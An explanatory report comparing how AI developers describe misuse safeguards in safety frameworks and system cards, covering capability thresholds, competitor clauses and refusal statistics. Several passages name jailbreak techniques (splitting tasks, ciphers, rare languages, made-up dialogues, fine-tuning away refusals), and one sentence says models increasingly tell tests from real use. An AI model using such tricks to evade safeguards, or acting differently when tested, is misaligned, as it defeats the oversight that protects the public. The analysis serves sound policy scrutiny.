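# Comparing AI developers' misuse safeguards through their safety frameworks and system cards

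## What safety frameworks, system cards and misuse safeguards are

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause harm. Developers of the most capable models worry mainly about models helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their safeguards range from training a model to refuse requests for this help to closing the accounts of people who keep making them.

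Developers describe their misuse safeguards in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A system card is a developer's report on the testing, risks and safeguards of one released model. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic and OpenAI use the term "system card", while Google calls its equivalent reports "model cards". Regulators, researchers and customers rarely have access to these companies' internal information, so they compare developers largely by what the developers publish.

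### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone wants a commercial chatbot's help making a dangerous virus. The first obstacle is restricted access. The person needs an account or a key to the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model, and the developer decides who gets one. The developer can release a model in stages, starting with small groups, or offer it only to approved users, and its terms of use give it grounds to revoke people's access.

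Next, a classifier may check the request. This is a separate automated system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic (2023) described using one to detect harmful requests and answers in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

Refusal training affects how the model responds to requests that reach it. Usually, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones, including refusals to help with crimes. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. Even a model that doesn't refuse may be unable to help because the developer removed the relevant material from its training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, OpenAI reduced the amount of certain content, such as inappropriate erotica, in GPT-4's training data and later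 trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

If the model does answer, a classifier can still block the answer before it reaches the user. The last safeguard is account monitoring, in which the developer looks for signs of misuse across a user's conversations and bans the user if it finds them. Monitoring often comes too late to stop a particular answer, but it can catch misuse that the other layers cannot detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives an example about car theft in which a user asks two questions that seem harmless on their own, each in a separate conversation: how to reach a car's ignition switch, and which of its wires have to touch.

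Splitting up a task in this way is one kind of jailbreak, an input designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. Other jailbreaks translate the request into Morse code or a language that was rare in the training data, or begin with a made-up dialogue in which an assistant answers criminal questions. Leading models now resist most of the well-known tricks, but people keep finding new ones. The *International AI Safety Report* update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cites a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other participants. Attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time, according to figures that developers had reported up to mid-2025.

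This is why developers stack the layers, an approach known as defence in depth. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were independent, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. Real misses are less independent than that. For example, a conversation held entirely in cipher may get past both the request classifier and the answer classifier for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attacks tailored to each layer in turn defeated the whole stack.

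Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate requests. A question about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack could come from a terrorist, but also from a student or a health official. Declining a legitimate request because it looks like a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a developer can nearly always reduce harmful answers by accepting more over-refusal.

### When anyone can download the model

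All of this assumes the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Someone who runs a copy at home needs no account, nobody monitors the conversations, and the developer's classifiers don't run unless the user installs them.

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, but it is not hard to undo by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, in this case on examples of compliance. Researchers have tried to make models permanently "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effect. They also report that filtering the training data is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though it may also deprive the model of some useful knowledge.

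Developers also cannot undo a release of weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but it cannot remove the copies people have already made, and a developer that discovers a flaw cannot force anyone to install the fix. A developer may therefore use one model name for both an app with classifiers and monitoring and a download with neither, so evidence about the app's safeguards does not apply to the download.

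### Where the documents come from

The system card, the older of the two documents, grew out of the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, final version 2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that every released model come with a short standard record, so that people could compare models before using them. The paper's worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. The record had nine headings, including intended use, training data, metrics and ethical considerations, and was meant to fill a page or two, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes. It focused mainly on fairness, meaning whether a model worked as well for one group of people as for another, and barely covered malicious users.

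In February 2022 Meta published what it called its first system card, which described how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the company used a new name because a product usually combines several models with other software and human decisions, and a card about one model misses how they work together. OpenAI adopted the term for its image generator DALL·E 2 and then for GPT-4.

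The GPT-4 system card has much in common with later ones. It reports that more than 50 outside experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI also compared an early version with few safeguards to the launch version, and the analysis covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. OpenAI found the launch version much safer in most cases but acknowledged that its measures "remain brittle in some cases".

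Anthropic published the first safety framework a few months later, on 19 September 2023. The idea came from METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center. The framework borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level has a capability threshold, the degree of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous ability but were too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if, among other things, access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements of the level they would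 reach. At level 2, the framework also required the company to publish a model card for each significant new model.

These if-then commitments bind a company only as far as it wishes. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), delivered to governments in Britain that November, Anthropic's chief executive called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

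The next step came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among them; DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have since become major suppliers of open-weight models, did not sign. Under the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out, each company undertook to:

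- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025;
- define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
- report publicly on what its models can do, where they fall short and which uses are inappropriate;
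- explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its models and its adherence to the framework.

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. They also contain a large exception, which lets a company withhold information that it judges would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Four more companies joined the commitments later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

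### Promises, test reports and behaviour

A safety framework is a company's promise about how it will handle models that may not exist yet. A system card reports tests that the company ran on its own model, usually before release. What happens when the public uses the model can differ from both, so comparisons go wrong when they treat promises, test results and public use as interchangeable.

Amodei's speech contains an example of a promise. He said that once a model became useful for making CBRN weapons, the versions open to the public "must never produce such information, even when red-teamed by world experts". A system card could add at most that certain experts tried for a certain number of hours and failed. Whether the promise holds depends on millions of later conversations with unselected users, some of them more persistent than the experts.

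Test reports cover less than a reader may assume. OpenAI's GPT-4 card leaves out custom fine-tuned versions and image input, and it draws partly on tests of similar but not identical versions of the model. Test reports also go out of date, because developers can change a classifier or retrain a model after the card is published. A few bad answers from a live chatbot don't prove that its developer broke a promise, since the framework may have covered only catastrophic harms.

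### What a comparison has to establish

How well a developer guards against misuse depends on whether its model could do serious harm, whether its safeguards would prevent that harm, and whether an outsider can check both.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help to cause severe harm, even if it would refuse to do so in normal use. Refusals can distort the results, because a model that declines half the questions in a virology test will score poorly even though it may know the answers. Some developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Others report a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refused question as correct and so gives an upper estimate of ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the tests might miss a dangerous ability.

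Correct answers alone do not show that a model is dangerous, because the attacker might have found them in a library. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools give. The result depends heavily on which other tools are used for comparison. In 2023, Anthropic chose search engines and textbooks and deliberately left out other companies' language models. Otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, and the standard would fall with every release.

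For the second question, the simplest measure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives no harmful help. OpenAI reports a similar measure as the safe completion rate. Such a rate means little without a figure for over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. A rate for plainly worded requests is also weak evidence of how well safeguards stop determined attackers, who use jailbreaks, and a rate for the model alone leaves out the classifiers around it. How much the rate matters also depends on the answer to the first question, because even rare failures matter in a very capable model, while a poor rate is tolerable in one that could not help an attacker anyway. For open-weight models, capability matters most, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

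The third question is often the hardest to answer favourably. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, no standardised audits, and wide differences in how much developers disclose about their safeguards. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Meta observed in 2022 that too much detail in a system card could help attackers reverse-engineer the system, and a full account of what a classifier misses would help them evade it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a developer has strong safeguards or none.

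## What safety frameworks promise about misuse

METR surveyed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and found the same main parts in most of them. A company names the model capabilities that worry it, usually assisting with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and sets thresholds for them. It promises to test its models against those thresholds, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and add misuse safeguards. It also describes when it would hold back a release or stop development, who inside the company is responsible, and how it will revise the policy.

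The frameworks share an outline, but companies set different thresholds, and crossing one delays a release at some companies but not at others.

The frameworks also differ in age. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a replacement was coming. Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* is from February 2025, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* is from 20 August 2025. Either company may have revised its promises since then.

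### A novice and a known weapon

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. All five companies treat this as a serious danger, but they promise different responses.

| Developer | Threshold | Safeguards | Who decides | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, monitoring for threats, protection of weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not expressly, but the protections must stay in place |
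| OpenAI, 2 | "High": meaningful help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, plus protection of weights | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Yes |
| Google, 3.1 | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Chosen case by case and defended in a written safety case | "The appropriate governance function" | Yes, with an exception for low-risk releases |
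| Meta, 1.1 | "High": significant uplift towards a listed catastrophic scenario | Whatever brings the risk down to "moderate" | Senior managers | Yes |
| xAI, August 2025 | None for ability; a limit on how many restricted biology and chemistry questions the model answers | Refusal training and filters | A "risk owner" responsible for each area | Yes, until the model meets the limit |

The model would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, so the company could not release it until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that this version made the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk stronger in practice. A critical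 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the text generally specifies no level of assurance for safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment". In the novice case, an outsider would not know in advance what evidence should satisfy OpenAI that its safeguards were sufficient.

Google's process follows a similar order. It tests a new model before the first outside release and looks for "alert thresholds", warning signs that the model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If the model reaches that level, staff choose and test safeguards, then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to release. Google releases the model to the general public only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. The framework does not identify that body or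 its members. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, it repeats the assessment only if it finds new or much better abilities that could undermine its original reasons for release.

Meta's 2025 framework has the plainest instruction. If a model gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, Meta classes the risk as critical and also stops development. One listed scenario, the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, is close to the novice case. A model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could already carry out with other tools, so Meta could have to stop developing a model one year but only delay the same model's release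 the next, if other tools had caught up.

xAI took a different approach in 2025. It set a limit on the model's behaviour: the model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. In the terms used earlier, that is a harmless response rate above 95%. A number is easier to check than a phrase such as "acceptable level", and the other four texts contain nothing like it for this case. But a model that knows how to make a weapon and one that knows nothing face the same limit, even though their failures have very different consequences. At exactly one answer in 20, a person who asked 20 restricted questions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the chances were independent. Real questions are not independent, and one answer rarely completes a weapon, but the sum shows that a 5% failure rate would be weak protection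 in a model that can really help.

Anthropic gives the fullest description of its safeguards. It promises classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which it trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. It also promises to control which trusted users can be exempt from the classifiers, pay people who report jailbreaks, and continually search for new attacks. But its policy does not make release depend on finding that these measures work well enough. Anthropic does recommend that every developer in its position make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard itself but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

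Anthropic also times its review differently, publishing its main risk assessments, called Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each release. The reports cover all publicly available models and some that only staff use. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

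At all five companies, the people who judge whether a model is safe work for the same organisation as the people who want to release it, and no outside body has a veto. The firmest rule shared by OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's frameworks is that some internal decision must come before general release. Each company decides how many hours of attack its safeguards must withstand and how many failures are too many.

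### What counts as help

An uplift threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has only the tools available in 2021, before chatbots could give much technical help. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so they do not rise as other companies' models improve.

Anthropic also uses a fixed reference date in its higher biological and chemical threshold, which concerns new weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests imagining that the team has access only to the best AI models of 2023. Its example team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic revised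 this definition in May 2026 to match the danger more closely. When a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying routes to a weapon.

A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a dangerous agent, using laboratory tools, without human intervention. At this threshold OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release, because the model would be dangerous even if nobody outside the company had access to it.

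Google has instead added a threshold below its main one. Since April 2026 it has tracked models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm". These models go through the same review before release, but Google does not require a full safety case for them. The lower threshold matters when the attacker is a novice, because a company that expects only limited casualties could otherwise decide the model falls outside its framework.

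Google's main threshold and this lower one also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones.

### Cyberattack

The frameworks diverge more on cyberattacks. A useful test case here is a model that can break into a well-protected company network by itself.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | None | No safeguard specific to cyberattack |
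| OpenAI, 2 | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws; "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too |
| Google, 3.1 | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case and internal approval before general release |
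| Meta, 1.1 | Scenarios including automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | No release at "High"; development stops at "Critical" |
| xAI, August 2025 | No numerical limit like the one for biology and chemistry | Refusals and filters |

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and one concerns AI that greatly speeds up research. None covers using the model to break into computers. OpenAI would require safeguards during development for a model that reached its "Critical" cyber threshold, but the same ability would trigger nothing specific in Anthropic's policy.

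Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no promise about cyberattacks, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the company kept one. The policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other misuse, including hacking, through its Usage Policy, and some legal duties through separate documents. The omission is odd because Anthropic's chief executive treats cyberattacks and biological weapons together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people can misuse AI "to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon" depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them.

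In 2026, OpenAI publicly applied the cyber threshold from its 2025 framework to a model, Astra, while it was rewriting that framework. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, which it was still preparing. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to *Path to Astra*. In the announcement, OpenAI defined the threshold in plain terms and said that the model required stronger safeguards. The new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin, so applying the threshold put a burden on OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had raised concerns about where OpenAI set its thresholds, particularly for cyber. The Astra case shows that a model could reach the cyber threshold, but not whether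 OpenAI set it in the right place.

For its cyberattack level, Google recommends the same protection of model weights as for its CBRN level, a standard it calls "Security Level 2+". This standard takes the second of five levels in a scale by RAND, an American research institute, and adds defences against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google acknowledges that a government's hackers might want to steal such a model, but argues that the benefits of stricter security would not outweigh the harm to innovation, because defenders can use AI too and society can adapt. It recommends stricter security for its AI research thresholds, up to RAND's fourth level.

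### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

All these promises become less firm if another developer releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each allow for this, though in different ways.

OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if another company releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* treated this provision as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

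Google considers competitors as part of its ordinary review, so it does not need an exception. When staff judge the remaining risk, they may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. If so, Google reasons, its own release is less likely to add much risk. Google may also accept lower security for a model's weights if other companies apply the same level to similar models. The framework does not require Google to disclose when it relies on either argument, or to remain safer than the competitor. It also allows Google to release weights openly if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

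Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis". When it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing high risk and uses this reasoning to justify going ahead, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how far that affected the decision. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release.

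The argument for these clauses is easy to see in the novice case. If a competitor's chatbot already gives full instructions for making the weapon, a would-be attacker can use that one. Strict safeguards on a second chatbot would then prevent little harm, but would still block legitimate questions from students and doctors. Google says more generally that some safeguards have much less value to society unless every company with a dangerous model adopts them.

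But the second chatbot may still add risk. It may explain things better, work in more languages or be available to people the first company has banned. If the first company later repairs its safeguards, the second chatbot becomes the easiest route to the weapon. Anthropic left competitors' models out of its uplift comparison in 2023 because including them could start a spiral in which the worst company sets the standard for all of them.

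OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this, particularly the duty to announce the change. Google's text offers the least, since outsiders might never learn that the company had relied on a competitor's weakness. All three versions also require facts about competitors that may be hard to get. If a developer publishes no tests of its safeguards, others have to guess how strong they are, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to assume they are weak.

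### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competitors were also the reason for the largest retreat in these policies so far, from Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the pledge covered both development and deployment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A footnote made one exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another leading developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Where that exception didn't apply, Anthropic would have had to hold back the model in the novice case until its safeguards were adequate.

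Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list contains the demand for a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says of these industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

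Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace of AI development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up more dangerous even though one company has kept its promise. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

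That admission is also the strongest reason to object, because a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and relied on its existing exception for competitors with weaker safeguards. Instead, it gave up the general promise before any competitor had forced it to choose.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay, both only for "highly capable" models, which it defines by their effect on AI research rather than their usefulness to attackers. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence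 that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Neither applies to a model merely because it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Even for a model that counts as highly capable, Anthropic would have to know a great deal about its competitors before either promise took effect, and it accepts that it will often lack this information.

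The definition began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A system card dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since the system card's conclusion concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns where the company's research is heading. The difference still matters for the promises to delay, which depend on a model that exists or is imminent.

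Anthropic's 2026 policy added some measures that are useful to outsiders. Risk Reports must describe the safeguards on each model covered and how well they work. The company must disclose each redaction, share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It also publishes a list of safety goals and will grade its own progress, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments". The reports themselves must undergo outside review only if they cover a highly capable model and omit information essential for judging the risk, or if the Trust requests it. Compared with the 2025 version, the 2026 policy gives outsiders more information about the novice case but fewer commitments to hold the company to.

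After version 3.0 appeared, readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit, and by the end of November it had done so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a model that advances the frontier to help improve future ones.

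These steps put Anthropic at a disadvantage because its American competitors are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He wants governments to set a slower pace for everyone and describes Anthropic's measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise.

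Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, is more sceptical that one company can lead the others towards safety. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own standard is "still woefully inadequate", so bringing competitors up to it achieves too little, while Anthropic's attempt to stay ahead pushes them to go faster. The November measures show that a company can pause without having promised to. But because Anthropic adopted them voluntarily, it can end them whenever it chooses. To change the policy itself, it need only consult the Trust, get the board's approval, and publish the change by the day it takes effect.

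## How system cards report refusals

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures for how often their models respond safely to harmful requests in tests. These figures can't be used directly to rank models, because even a single model can have different rates in different settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's chat site, where Anthropic also gave the model a set of standing instructions.

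Before using a refusal figure from a system card, a reader needs to know who chose the prompts, who graded the answers, which rules the graders applied and which safeguards were running.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic sends the model single requests that are harmful or clearly break its Usage Policy. The requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model can respond harmlessly by refusing or by steering the person towards something safe.

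For this test, Anthropic switches off the product's extra safeguards, such as real-time classifiers, so the result mostly reflects refusal training. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in 5.33% of cases through the API, but in normal use a classifier might have blocked some of those answers.

Anthropic grades strictly. In one case the model declined to say how much of a drug to inject, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counted many such answers as failures because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Another developer might consider the same advice harm reduction and pass it. Illegal drugs account for most of the gap in the overall rate between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic released before it. Disordered eating and targeted violence account for some of the rest. Fable 5.1's lower overall rate is therefore weak evidence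 that it is more willing than Claude Opus 5 to help with weapons.

Longer conversations provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including their aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. The simulated user gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 passed 73% of the conversations about biological weapons through the API, down from 94% for its predecessor, Fable 5. On claude.ai, the pass rate fell less, from 92% to 89%.

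The length of the exchange can affect results more than the choice of model. On child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single requests through the API but behaved appropriately in only 84% of conversations, plus or minus six points. Single-request tests cannot detect failures that appear only after several messages. Anthropic's reviewers found that across subjects the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more easily swayed than the previous model when a user presented a harmful request as, for example, a historical exercise.

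Even within this card, Anthropic grades conversations on each subject by separate criteria and warns against comparing scores across subjects. A lower score on one subject therefore does not mean that the model is less safe there. For example, in its new test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion), Anthropic counts partial help as a failure even if the model stops before completing the task.

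### What the system prompt changes

The standing instructions on claude.ai are a system prompt, text that the operator of a service gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic writes claude.ai's system prompt and includes safety instructions in it. A company that builds its own product on the API can write a different prompt or use none.

Anthropic ran its single-request test on several models, with and without the claude.ai prompt. It also measured over-refusal, using legitimate requests on sensitive subjects in the same 16 areas and seven languages.

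| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 has the worst harmless response rate of the four models through the API, but it ties with Fable 5 for the best rate on claude.ai, where Opus 5 has the worst. The ranking differs between the two even though one company ran all the tests on the same prompts.

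The higher figure is a better guide to what most claude.ai users will see, because they never try to get around its instructions. Someone who wants to misuse the model can open an API account and leave out the safety instructions, so 94.67% is closer to the resistance they would meet from the model itself, though neither column measures resistance to jailbreaks. The classifiers are harder to avoid, because Anthropic also runs safeguards on API traffic. Anthropic encourages API developers to add their own safety instructions, particularly for child safety, but a malicious developer has no reason to do so.

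### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on a set of conversations representative of challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because their scores on an older set had become too high to show further progress. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

OpenAI reports a safe completion rate, the share of answers in which neither the text nor any action the model takes breaks OpenAI's safety policies. Like Anthropic, OpenAI switches off the surrounding safeguards for this test. The measure's name comes from a change in training that OpenAI explained in its card for GPT-5. Developers had usually trained models either to help as much as possible or to refuse outright. OpenAI found that this approach could fail when the purpose of a request was obscured,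 so it moved towards training models to give whatever help is safe.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update to ChatGPT, scores six models on how often they respond safely to prompts about eight kinds of content. GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two new models, responded safely to 95.9% of the prompts about violent illicit behaviour, 99.7% of those about non-violent illicit behaviour and 90.6% of those about extremism. The other categories are hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content and sexual content involving minors. Biological weapons and hacking don't have their own categories, so readers can learn little from these scores about the dangers that safety frameworks concentrate on. OpenAI covers those dangers in a separate part of the card.

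Some categories also seem to contain few prompts. The six models' extremism scores take only three values (94.3%, 92.5% and 90.6%), which match 50, 49 and 48 safe answers out of 53. This suggests that the test has about 53 prompts. If so, one more unsafe answer lowers the score by almost two points. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 94.3%, nearly four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it in ChatGPT, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

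### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The choice of prompts alone can reverse a ranking. Imagine a model that responds safely to 99% of easy harmful prompts and 80% of hard ones. Its score on a test depends on the mix:

- if 90% of the prompts are easy, it scores 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%;
- if 30% of the prompts are easy, it scores 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 80% = 85.7%.

A rival model that is worse on both kinds of prompt, with 98% on easy ones and 75% on hard ones, would score 95.7% on the easier test. That is ten points more than the better model gets on the harder test, so the worse model would rank first if its developer used only the easier test and the other developer used only the harder one.

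Anthropic's set contains requests that are harmful or clearly against its rules, while OpenAI picked cases that its models had already had trouble with. The scores of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 95.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on violent illicit behaviour therefore don't show that the two models are about equally safe. Readers can't correct for the difference because they would need both models' results on the same easy and hard prompts.

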